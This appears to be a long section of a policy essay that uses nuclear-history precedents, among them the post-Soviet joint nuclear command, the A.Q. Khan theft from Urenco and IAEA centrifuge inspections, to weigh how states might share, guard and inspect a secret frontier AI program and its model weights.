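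In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so the rate of false alarms matters much more. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations could have flagged none of them. After deployment, Anthropic found false alarms in conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

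Test results like these can be secret even if the model learned only from public text. The internet has many claims about how bombs work, some of them wrong. If a weapon scientist marks one of the model's answers as correct, a reader learns which claim to believe. A list of the questions the testers considered most dangerous would also reveal which steps are hard.

Atomic secrecy law makes testing AI models for nuclear risks unlike other work with foreign evaluators. In unclassified work on other safeguards, Anthropic gave American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, and at times its staff spoke to them daily. British testers could receive Restricted Data only for the purposes in the 1958 US-UK agreement, such as planning defense or improving British weapons, and checking a commercial chatbot does not clearly fit any of them. The two governments could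 probably find a way to allow it, since Britain has its own cleared weapon scientists. Testers from Japan or Brazil would have no such agreement.

An international body's staff would be in much the same position as Anthropic's. They could receive warning signs, artificial prompts and overall scores, but not the reasons behind them, so they would have to trust the American testers' labels. A member that suspected the United States of hiding a dangerous result, or of exaggerating one to keep a model out of the body's hands, could not check. As a partial solution, each nuclear-armed member could test the model with its own weapon scientists and report only whether it passed. If rivals agreed, that would be reassuring, but a disagreement would be hard to settle without someone disclosing secrets.

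### Whether a model could itself be Restricted Data

It is an open legal question whether the weights of an AI model could be Restricted Data. Congress wrote the definition long before anyone had trained a language model, and no court has applied it to one. The answer probably depends on how the model acquired its information.

The case that the law covers a model is stronger if its developers trained it on secret weapon documents. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* still describe Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The criminal penalties of 1946, which today's Act largely preserves, apply to any document, instrument or information "involving or incorporating" such data. If users could extract a secret design from the model, a prosecutor could argue that the weights incorporated it, just as an encrypted file would. A defense lawyer could reply that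 nobody can read a design in the weights, and that a model may have learned very little from any one document. Someone with a clearance would have to test the model to find out what it had learned, and the test results might be secret too.

The definition of Restricted Data does not require the data to come from the government, so a correct weapon design that a model worked out from public physics could be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it. The government has taken a similar view of what people write. In 1979 it got a court order to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the law covered such work.

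A model's weights would not necessarily be secret just because its output was. The law restricts what a physicist who can design a bomb may disclose, but it does not treat him as a classified document or stop him from moving abroad. Unlike a physicist, though, weights can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could get the same bomb design. I think the text of the definition supports covering the output more clearly than covering the weights, but a government that wanted to keep a model at home could make a plausible case for both.

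This matters for a transfer because a program might mix nuclear and other work. Anthropic has suggested that Claude could draw on fifty years of Energy Department research under the Genesis Mission. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that classified weapon systems remain on closed networks, so this need not involve weapon data. If a government trained its best model on weapon data, it might be unable to hand over the weights without an act of Congress or a treaty, even if that data were a tiny part of the model's training. It would be safer to train a separate model for nuclear work from the start, and to keep a record of the main model's training data so that the government could prove to Congress and the international body's lawyers that it included no weapon data.

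## The joint command over Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991–1993

The 1946 plans would have put nuclear weapons under an international authority, but they never took effect. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan tried something similar with an existing arsenal. All four had strategic nuclear weapons (those able to reach the United States) on their soil, and they agreed to keep them under one command, an arrangement that lasted about eighteen months.

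### The December agreements

Russia, Ukraine and Belarus founded the Commonwealth of Independent States on December 8, 1991. Eight more republics joined on December 21 at Alma-Ata, then the capital of Kazakhstan. The New York Times' *The End of the Soviet Union* (1991) gives the texts they signed, which describe the Commonwealth as "neither a state nor a super-state structure". The four states with strategic weapons also signed a separate nuclear agreement, with these main terms:

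- The Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons, with the agreement of the other three leaders and under procedures that all four would draw up.
- Belarus and Ukraine would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.
- Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would send their tactical weapons, the short-range ones for use on a battlefield, to be dismantled under joint supervision by July 1, 1992.

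The rule on launch decisions was to last only until Belarus and Ukraine had no weapons left. Kazakhstan did not promise to join the treaty. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told reporters that a separate agreement would settle the question of the country's strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*.

The leaders gave interim command of the armed forces to Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defense minister. On December 30, in Minsk, the Commonwealth set up a joint command for the strategic forces. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky 1995) reports that Russia would decide on use in consultation with the other three, a weaker condition than the agreement the Alma-Ata text required. In an attack there might have been no time for either, because a long-range missile takes about half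 an hour to arrive.

### What was on whose soil

Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* puts the weapons outside Russia at more than 3,000 strategic and at least 3,000 tactical. The strategic ones were divided roughly as follows:

| State | Long-range missiles | Heavy bombers | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176 | About 44 | About 1,900 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | About 40 | About 1,400 |
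| Belarus | 81 | None | 81 |

Ukraine's missiles were 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for 1,240 warheads in all. Bombers accounted for the rest.

The Soviet Union declared 54 missiles in Belarus in September 1990, and Skootsky notes that another 27 apparently arrived between then and the breakup. An inventory of an AI program would also go out of date if work continued while the parties negotiated.

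The tactical weapons moved first, and Ukraine had sent about half of its 2,200 to Russia by early February 1992. President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the shipments in March because he had no adequate assurance that Russia would destroy the weapons. The acting defense minister of Belarus also complained that he knew little about where or how Russia was destroying them. Russia and Ukraine signed a second agreement in April, and the last tactical weapons left Ukraine on May 5. A state that gave up an AI model on condition that the recipient later delete it would have the same worry and less chance of being reassured, because nobody could confirm the deletion.

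### Who could order, block or carry out a launch

Moscow controlled the Soviet launch system. Missile crews could not fire without codes, which the General Staff would send after an order from the country's leaders. On December 25, 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev gave up his portable terminal for authorizing a launch, and it went to Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Shaposhnikov had another, and he commanded the missile crews in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

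The other three presidents had a right to be asked before a launch, but the system did not need a code from them. Their veto therefore rested on a political promise, much like Britain's right during the Second World War to consent to the use of the American bomb.

Some officials claimed more power than that. Nazarbayev said in February 1993 that he could veto the use of the weapons in Kazakhstan. In April 1992 the Ukrainian parliament declared a right to control their "nonuse", and a year later Yuriy Kostenko, a minister who led a parliamentary working group, said Ukrainian specialists believed they could prevent a launch, but nobody demonstrated this. Ukraine could probably have disabled missiles by sending troops to the silos or cutting cables, but that would have taken longer than a launch.

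### Two oaths

Ukraine started to build its own army from the Soviet units on its territory. Nearly 75 percent of the officers in Soviet Ukraine in 1990 were ethnic Russians, according to hromadske's *Two oaths and officer honour*. The new state asked the officers to swear loyalty to the people of Ukraine. On January 3, 1992, 28 generals and more than 300 officers did so at the defense ministry, according to the historian Yaroslav Tynchenko. Shaposhnikov complained about the hasty division of the armed forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Starts Swearing In Its Own Soldiers* reported that a member of the Ukrainian parliament's military commission replied that this was not Shaposhnikov's business and that nobody was being forced to take the oath.

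The strategic forces answered to the joint command, so they were supposed to stay out of this. Two cases from February 1992 show why that was difficult. Both come from Ukrainian newspapers that the American government translated in JPRS's *Central Eurasia Military Affairs* (1992).

The first was a heavy bomber division at Uzin, near Kyiv. Its superiors in Smolensk and Moscow thought they were losing control of the division and planned to move its aircraft away. The air force commander warned by telegram that he could not guarantee to provide for the servicemen and their families. About 5,000 people lived at the garrison. When the plan leaked on February 13, the division placed two armored recovery vehicles beside the runway, ready to block it. The division commander, General Bashkirov, was flying to Smolensk when his aircraft lost an engine. The army command ordered the crew to keep going,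 but air traffic controllers in Kyiv let it land at Uzin. That evening Bashkirov, his staff and a refueling regiment took the Ukrainian oath.

Moscow dismissed him the next day, but Kravchuk had the order reversed seven hours and four minutes later. This account appeared in the parliament's newspaper, which sided with the division but still reported that some men refused the oath. Some of those who refused came from Russia or had apartments there, and others expected faster promotion elsewhere.

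The second case was a missile division in the western city of Lutsk. It had lost its purpose in April 1991, when it destroyed the last of its intermediate-range missiles under a treaty with the United States. Moscow promised new equipment, but it did not come. Officers were told to swear loyalty first to Russia, then to the Commonwealth, while Kyiv wanted them to swear to Ukraine. On February 10 some of them took the Ukrainian oath in a city square, and the next day the division's commander passed on an order dismissing them from the Commonwealth forces. He had told one of them beforehand that taking the oath was his own decision but that he would lose his post for it.

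At Uzin, the Ukrainian president could protect the officers who took the oath, but no one had the authority to make the two sets of orders compatible. Officers who declined the oath also fared badly. The Ukrainian army newspaper reported that they were serving on temporary contracts, and the Russian army newspaper reported in March that they would leave the Kyiv military district.

General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, the highest-ranking rocket officer in Ukraine, led the 43rd Rocket Army, which operated all the long-range missiles there. For two years he put off deciding whether to swear allegiance to Ukraine. In early 1994 the Ukrainian defense minister summoned him and two of his generals and gave them fifteen minutes to decide. Mikhtyuk and one of the others took the oath. When Mikhtyuk asked his own deputies whether they would take it, all but one refused and asked to transfer to Russia.

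### Pay, apartments and training

The joint command had no treasury. In February 1992 a Russian government decree revised servicemen's pay, doubled some allowances, and left Shaposhnikov to work out how to count years of service. The Ukrainian government gradually took over the upkeep of the rocket troops in Ukraine. That September a Ukrainian general said the strategic forces were under Ukraine's administrative control and the Commonwealth's operational control. Administrative control covered matters such as pay, housing, supplies and appointments, while operational control was the power to give combat orders.

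Housing influenced many decisions about loyalty, because an officer who moved to another state might lose his apartment and have no claim to a new one. It was still a problem in March 1994, after the political questions had been settled. About 6,000 officers and warrant officers of the 43rd Rocket Army would lose their jobs when it was dismantled, and the Ukrainian government said it could house only 3,500 of them. The U.S. Congress had added housing for former rocket troops to its aid program in November 1993.

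Training also depended on other republics. A tactical missile brigade in the Odessa district reported that Ukraine had no units for training its specialists, that nobody had sent the previous autumn's recruits to Russia for training, and that all its officers had graduated from schools in Russia. Qualified officers were leaving a storage site whose warheads had already gone. Replacing them would have been slow because they had needed an exceptionally high clearance and a new certificate every five years.

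### Possession without codes

By 1993 Ukraine had the missiles, silos, bases and a growing share of the servicemen, but Moscow had the launch codes, the specialists who serviced the warheads and the factories that could dismantle them. In November 1992 Shaposhnikov said that Ukraine had too few nuclear experts to maintain its weapons properly. When Ukraine began removing ten SS-19s from their silos in July 1993, the warheads stayed in the country under Russian supervision and maintenance.

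That September, General Yevgeny Maslin, who was in charge of Russia's nuclear munitions, said that Ukraine had "full control" of the weapons on its territory but could not launch them. Bomber crews had joined the Ukrainian armed forces over the previous eighteen months, he said, while Russia still had operational control of the missile troops.

Could Ukraine have broken the codes? It had good engineers for the job, since Ukrainian firms had made the control and guidance systems for Soviet missiles, according to the Russian rocket forces' commander. Skootsky collects a series of estimates:

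- In December 1992 senior Russian officers said Ukraine was trying and could succeed in six months to a year.
- In May 1993 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defense committee said Ukraine could retarget the missiles in eight months to a year.
- In June an unnamed American intelligence analyst said Ukraine would be able to launch within months.
- In July the head of Hartron, a Ukrainian guidance firm, said Ukraine could develop its own means of launching them.

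The Ukrainian government denied that it was trying to gain the ability to launch the weapons. Its first deputy defense minister reportedly said in August that the work was almost done, but two days later his ministry denied that he had said so. In October, Kravchuk said that Ukraine had the potential but had not set itself the task. Russian officials had a reason to exaggerate the danger, and some Ukrainians may have wanted a stronger bargaining position. The first Russian deadline passed at the end of 1993 without any public sign that Ukraine could launch the weapons, but this does not show that it never could have.

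Codes can delay someone who has the hardware, by about a year according to the Russian estimates. Strong encryption might protect model weights for far longer, but the weights have to be decrypted before anyone can run the model, so protecting them is a different problem from locking a missile. Maintenance may be the more useful comparison, because a stolen warhead becomes unreliable without specialists to service it, while a copied model needs only working computers.

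### The end of the joint command

In January 1993 the Russian defense minister, Pavel Grachev, demanded that the other three states place their nuclear weapons under Russian control. Shaposhnikov, the marshal who headed the joint command, agreed in principle. He said that nuclear weapons had to belong to a state, and "I am not a state". The Ukrainian and Kazakh governments refused Grachev's demand. General Ivan Bizhan of Ukraine said that his country should have administrative control and that the unified command, not Russia, should have operational control.

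In June the Commonwealth's defense ministers abolished the joint command, as Russia had wanted. Shaposhnikov became secretary of Yeltsin's security council, and his part in authorizing launches passed to Grachev. The Ukrainian parliament responded in July by voting 226 to 15 for a defense doctrine that treated the strategic weapons on Ukraine's territory as Ukrainian property. In August the chairman of its foreign relations committee pointed out that the missiles still formally belonged to the Commonwealth, which had no military forces.

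The command had probably been failing for some time. Its members never agreed on its purpose. Ukraine saw it as a way to keep the weapons out of Russian hands until they were destroyed, whereas Russia saw it as a temporary cover for its own control. Shaposhnikov also could do nothing without the Russian General Staff, and no other member had the people or money to offer him an alternative.

### The price of the warheads

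The remaining question was what Ukraine would get for giving up its warheads. In early 1993 it asked for security guarantees, help dismantling the warheads and compensation for the nuclear material. In July its defense minister said it needed at least $3 billion in aid, while the United States was offering $135 million to $175 million.

At Massandra, in Crimea, on September 3, 1993, Yeltsin and Kravchuk tried to settle the dispute over the warheads in Ukraine. They agreed that Russia would take the warheads and supply low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power reactors. Eighteen days later Russia annulled the agreement, accusing Ukraine of excluding the SS-24s in a handwritten amendment added after the signing. Ukraine said the amendment was already there at the signing.

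In October, Ukrainian customs officers held two warheads at a railway station near Kyiv for seventeen days. They wanted Russian officials to fill out the export forms again, because the originals did not confirm that Russia would pay.

The United States then joined the negotiations. On January 14, 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia, at least 200 of them within ten months. In the same period, Russia would provide Ukraine with reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million to start the process. The United States and Russia also promised Ukraine security assurances once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including respect for its borders and a commitment not to use force or economic pressure against it. Britain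 joined them in giving the assurances in Budapest on December 5, 1994.

The exchange of fuel for warheads worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine on June 1, 1996. But Russia broke its security assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The only enforcement provisions were promises to consult and to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Each party to a transfer should therefore be skeptical of promises to be fulfilled after it has given up what it had, and prefer compensation that arrives with each delivery.

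### Keeping the weapon scientists at home

Western governments also worried, with reason, that unpaid Soviet weapon scientists would work for other states. In June 1993, scientists at the two main Russian weapon laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, threatened to strike over pay and safety, and the atomic energy ministry said it had no money for them.

In October 1992 the American Congress allowed its disarmament aid to fund science centers for former Soviet weapon scientists. The next month the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapon scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the center paid approved participants directly, bypassing their institutes' managers. Over roughly two decades it funded more than $800 million of projects, supporting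 more than 70,000 scientists and engineers.

Those totals measure how many people received money, not how many would otherwise have gone to Iran or North Korea. The best evidence on the second number is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About 20 percent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the survey measured stated willingness rather than actual moves, and grant winners may have differed from the rest to begin with. Critics also objected that many recipients kept their jobs at weapons institutes, so the grants may have helped those institutes survive. Russia left the center in 2015, and its headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

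The grants were persuasive because Russian salaries had collapsed. Frontier AI researchers can earn large sums from private companies, so an international body could not retain them with modest stipends.

### A collapsing state and a functioning one

This case differs from a planned transfer mainly because the Soviet Union ceased to exist within weeks of the first agreement, leaving nobody to carry out the handover. Its successors had not yet settled pay, citizenship, property or command. A government that chose to transfer an AI program could settle these matters beforehand. It could order its staff to cooperate, guarantee their pensions, and let those who refused to serve the new body move to other work without losing their homes.

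A functioning host state would also be a stronger rival to the new body. Russia was in deep economic trouble in 1992 and still absorbed the joint command, because it had the codes, the factories and most of the experts. Such a state would have the same advantages and more money. The host could take back control without breaking the agreement, by being the only member able to do the work. The body would need its own budget and specialists from the start, and a key to the weights that no member could use alone.

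Ukraine and Belarus had agreed to give up their weapons, so the joint command only had to look after the weapons until they were removed. An AI body, by contrast, would have to run its models and train new ones for years, which would give its members many more occasions to disagree.

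## Urenco: secret centrifuges owned by three states

Urenco, which enriches uranium under the joint supervision of Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, has used secret technology for more than fifty years, while the joint command over Soviet missiles ended after about eighteen months. Urenco's founding treaty lets each state nominate companies to hold its share, and two German energy firms own the German third. Urenco has built plants abroad without giving the host countries its designs, and international inspectors visit its most sensitive halls. It also suffered one of the most damaging technology thefts of the nuclear age.

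### What a centrifuge does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs usually need about 90 percent.

A centrifuge spins uranium, in the form of a gas, inside a thin cylinder called a rotor. The rotor turns in a vacuum, so fast that its wall moves faster than sound. The heavier molecules press toward the wall a little more strongly, so the gas near the center has slightly more uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

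The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant that has raised natural uranium to 4 percent has done about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A state with a fuel plant could therefore enrich its fuel to bomb grade fairly quickly.

The physics of gas centrifuges is public, but how to build a rotor that survives spinning at high speed for years is secret, and depends on its materials, bearings and balance. Centrifuge plants use much less electricity than gaseous diffusion plants, so a government can hide one more easily. In the 1960s the United States insisted that the Netherlands and other countries classify the technology, partly because it feared a foreigner might get the designs, according to *Part 1* (2021), which summarizes a British archive file on the theft.

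### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each had a centrifuge program when they signed the Treaty of Almelo on March 4, 1970. The *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (Tractatenblad, 1970), signed the same day, protected the secrets they exchanged before the main treaty took effect in July 1971.

*Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (UK Government, 1971) created a Joint Committee with one representative from each state. The committee decides everything unanimously, and its instructions bind the joint companies. It must approve any transfer of information, licenses or equipment from the collaboration outside the three countries. It also approves the sites of major plants.

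The treaty barred the three states from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A state that wanted to start a new commercial research program first had to offer it to the joint companies, which had four months to accept. The joint companies could not make weapons-grade uranium, but the treaty did not require Britain to give up the nuclear weapons it already had.

The security rules are in an annex to the treaty:

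- **Common standards.** Each state protects the shared secrets under its own rules, which may not be weaker than an agreed minimum. A table matches the national markings, so that a British "Secret" document is "Geheim" in both Germany and the Netherlands.
- **Control by the originator.** A state that receives another's secret may not lower its classification without consent.
- **Recognition of clearances.** A visitor may see secrets in another partner country if his own state has cleared him to that level. Its security agency must confirm this in writing beforehand and specify the subjects and the period.
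- **Breaches.** A state must report a loss or suspected leak without delay, but only the state where it happened may investigate and prosecute.

During the war, General Groves accepted British clearances without asking what checks the British had done. The Urenco partners also accepted each other's clearances, but they had agreed on minimum standards and could ask each other's security agencies for reports. Each partner still depended on the others to notice and admit their own mistakes.

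Under the treaty, each state would also license its existing inventions to the joint companies free of charge. Three experts, one from each state, would later judge how much each state's work had contributed to the first joint plant and set royalties accordingly. The partners could therefore begin before they had agreed on whose centrifuge was best. States that pooled AI research could use the same method, although tracing a model's performance to particular inventions would be harder.

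A state could leave after ten years by giving one year's notice, but its duties to protect secrets and prevent the spread of weapons would continue until the partners replaced them. The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, lists no termination.

### How Khan got access

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO worked for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. As a subcontractor's employee, Khan was organizationally removed from the committee that supervised the secrets.

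Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that the three governments had agreed to let nationals of other countries see confidential centrifuge information only with the Joint Committee's express approval, and that nobody had asked for approval in Khan's case (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc554-71*, 1979). The British archive file is inconsistent about Khan's Dutch clearance. According to one passage, he was cleared only for "restricted" material and was given secret work through a misunderstanding, but according to another, he was cleared for secrets. The file also records that a security officer had to retire for not telling the committee about him.

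FDO sent Khan to Almelo, where he spent 16 days translating documents on a German centrifuge. He could enter the production area, and people saw him there carrying a writing pad. He also took documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

Khan's motives probably changed while he was there. The British file gives no reason to think he was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. But India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan reportedly wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that year to offer his services, according to *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007), a report for a Dutch campaign against the arms trade. If his motives did change then, only a new check after the Indian test could have found anything.

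The archive file also points to a flaw in the rules. Officials assumed that a person with a clearance could see information that might help a country build a bomb, but clearance vetting was not designed to judge that risk. An AI body that admitted staff based on national clearances would have the same gap, and would need a separate check on what a person could do with the knowledge in their home country.

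### The warnings

Several people in the Netherlands suspected Khan. The main whistleblower was Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. Most of the dates below come from *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal Dutch Interior Ministry memo on how the state had treated him, and the description of the trade fair comes from Slijper.

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously about a foreign colleague | He saw no sign of action |
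| October 1975 | Khan behaved suspiciously at a nuclear trade fair in Basel | FDO moved him to other work |
| September 1976 | Veerman gave the parent company's directors details, with an officer of the Dutch security service present | The partner governments heard nothing |
| Mid-1977 | Veerman showed FDO a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret items | In October, FDO sought permission to dismiss Veerman, citing too little work |

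Khan had gone to Pakistan by the end of 1975, so only the first two warnings could have stopped him from leaving with what he knew. The ministry could not establish whether Veerman had named Khan in the telephone calls, and Veerman's own accounts varied over the years. It is therefore less clear that the Dutch could have caught Khan in time than that they should have told their partners afterward.

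Veerman lost his job in July 1978. In 1986 the Dutch ombudsman found no direct link between the dismissal and what he had told the security service. The country's whistleblower authority later concluded that the dismissal was probably connected with his warnings and that his employer had wronged him. An AI body could reduce this risk by letting its contractors' employees report directly to its own security office.

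Another warning concerned Henk Slebos, a university friend of Khan's who worked for a different Urenco subcontractor. His employer, Nico Zondag, told investigators that Slebos had met a Pakistani former classmate in Basel, and the security service decided an investigation was not worthwhile. Zondag also recalled telling the Dutch company's security staff that Slebos was about to fly to Pakistan with centrifuge drawings, and said they asked him why he did not go along and grab the suitcase. Slebos later admitted supplying Khan's project for years.

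### What the theft cost

From Pakistan, Khan kept asking his former colleagues for help. His project bought 6,200 steel tubes, as well as inverters, electrical devices that can control a centrifuge's speed. Ordinary factories also use inverters, so British exporters needed no license for them until November 1978, when the government began to control those with frequencies suited to centrifuges. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who raised the case, argued that Britain might have acted sooner had it known about Khan. He was probably right, since the inverter order would have looked much more suspicious if it had been linked to Khan.

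The Dutch government's 1979 inquiry concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, according to kernenergieinnederland.nl (2005), a Dutch site on nuclear history. This probably included parts of an advanced machine called the 4-M. Parliament received an edited version of the report in 1980 that omitted the 4-M, and the full report came out only in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

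A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the verdict was overturned because of a procedural error. In 2004 the Dutch government confirmed that centrifuge technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea as well as Pakistan and Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, has claimed that the Americans twice told the Dutch not to arrest Khan. If so, an ally with other priorities also helped him stay free.

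### What the partners changed

The Dutch security service heard Veerman's account in September 1976, but the Joint Committee learned of the case only after press reports in 1979. Lamont said Britain had received no satisfactory explanation for the delay. Dalyell suspected that Dutch officials had been too embarrassed to speak. In January 1980 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said they might not have fully grasped what Khan was doing (Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W* (1980)).

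In June 1979 the Joint Committee asked Urenco to review security at all three industrial partners. *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) shows that the governments' own security experts objected in October. They thought the committee should have asked them, not the company, to report on how the partner countries applied the classification rules. The dispute was partly about whose job this was, but the objection was reasonable because a company is badly placed to criticize the governments that supervise it.

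The committee decided that the existing rules were adequate in principle and that the partners had to apply them properly. It arranged closer monitoring and regular reports from each country's security authorities. The treaty had always allowed the committee to ask for such reports, so the main change was to make them routine. Lamont said each government was still essentially responsible for carrying out the rules.

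That was a modest response to a serious failure. Nobody outside the Netherlands had a list of who was working on the Dutch part of the project, so nobody could notice that one of them had never received approval. An international AI body could keep one register of everyone with access, including contractors' staff, and block anyone not on it from using its computers.

### Closed machines on foreign soil

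Urenco later built a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010. American staff run it, but specialists from the manufacturer assemble and install the centrifuges, which are sealed to the staff. The operators need to know how much gas goes in and how enriched it comes out, but they don't need to know how the rotor works. The arrangement is practical because the rotors can run for many years without anyone opening the casing. A host that depends on the supplier for regular updates, as F-35 buyers do for the fighter's software, is in a weaker position.

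Using Urenco's centrifuges in the United States required more than a commercial contract. The Joint Committee had to agree unanimously to send equipment abroad, and the three governments signed a treaty with the United States in Washington in 1992. *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) describes the treaty as a framework for a joint venture in the United States that would use the European process. The United States also treats the centrifuge design as Restricted Data, so American criminal law protects it.

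France was harder to fit in because it wanted a share of the technology business as well as machines. The Treaty of Cardiff (2005), published by the UK Government, allowed the French company Areva to use Urenco's process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium. Areva also became co-owner of the firm that develops and makes the centrifuges. A 2011 agreement signed in Paris covered French use of the machines in the United States. Each new combination of owner and host needed its own treaty, so an AI body that placed equipment in many countries would have to negotiate a standard agreement early on.

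The treaties do not physically stop a host country from opening a centrifuge. The United States had developed its own large centrifuges and could have taken a European one apart, but it would have lost the supplier and damaged relations with three allies for a design it did not urgently need. A host without its own technology would be more tempted, although it would still have to learn how to manufacture the design.

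### Inspecting a secret hall

West Germany and the Netherlands had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to verify that promise. Comparing the uranium that entered a plant with what left it would not show whether the operator had brought in undeclared uranium or rearranged pipes to make bomb material. To check for either, inspectors had to enter the cascade halls, where a trained visitor might learn something about the design.

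According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), this problem delayed agreement for more than a decade. In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology, including the three Urenco partners, the United States and Japan, began talks with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate (Menzel, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). Some governments suspected that the United States wanted to stop others from enriching uranium at all. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities. The delegates negotiated specific measures and left that dispute unresolved.

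They finished on February 4, 1983, with a method called limited-frequency unannounced access. It works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors already visit the plant regularly to check its records and measure its uranium.
2. A few times a year, without warning, they ask to enter the cascade halls. The operator must let them in within about two hours.
3. They walk along an agreed route, escorted by plant staff, and check whether the pipes and equipment are as the operator declared them.
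4. They can measure the gamma rays from uranium in the pipes to confirm that it is low-enriched.

The two hours give the operator time to cover a sensitive part or put away a drawing, but not to rebuild a cascade and remove the traces of what it made. The rotors stay inside their casings, and the measurement shows what the gas contains but not how the machine enriched it. The agreement applied equally to all the technology holders, so none could complain that inspections exposed only its own plants. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* calls the method effective and efficient, but its author was describing techniques developed for the project, and the abstract does not report how often they would detect cheating.

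The method also took time to carry out. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls still negotiating with the Urenco countries and the United States in 1985. The method could not find undeclared plants. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had no access to the plant Khan built there.

The method works only if inspectors can get the evidence they need without seeing the secret. Inspectors at an AI data center could probably count chips and measure electricity use without seeing the model. Those measurements would show how much computing was being done but not whether it was training a dangerous model, and there is no accepted equivalent of the gamma-ray reading. Inspectors might instead run agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights, but they would need to know that the operator had given them the right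 model.

### Why it lasted when the 1946 plans failed

Urenco had only three owners, all NATO members. With so few, unanimous decisions were manageable, and mutual recognition of clearances was reasonable because the three security services already worked together. The 1946 plans, by contrast, depended on Soviet participation, and the United States already distrusted the Soviet Union. But because the Urenco owners were friendly, Britain and West Germany had little reason to check Dutch security until newspapers wrote about it. A body with forty members would need majority votes on routine matters, and therefore more safeguards for members who lost a vote.

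Selling enriched uranium to power companies also gave the partners a steady reason to stay together, even after a scandal. Urenco could sell it without revealing how it was made. The 1946 authority would have sold electricity and isotopes too, but its main purpose was to control bombs. An AI body could earn money by selling access to models that stayed on its own servers, though this would protect its secrets less well, because customers can learn a good deal about a model by questioning it, whereas a fuel pellet reveals almost nothing about a centrifuge rotor.

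Outside inspection seems to have mattered less to Urenco's survival. It reassured other countries that the German and Dutch plants were not making bomb material, and without it the partners would have had more trouble justifying the enterprise. But the inspectors and the technology holders did not agree on access to the centrifuge halls until more than eleven years after the treaty took effect. Before that, European inspections and the partners' trust in one another were enough.

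Timing probably mattered most, because in 1970 all three partners had promising centrifuges and none had a commercial lead to lose by joining. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb and was being asked to give up that position to a rival. A government whose secret AI program led the world would be much closer to the American position. The Almelo model fits better with the proposal for middle powers to pool their chips and researchers, since none of them has a frontier lead to give up. It could still fit a transfer if the leading state expected others to catch up soon, because its lead would then be worth less than a permanent share in the joint program.

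## Custody and copying of model weights

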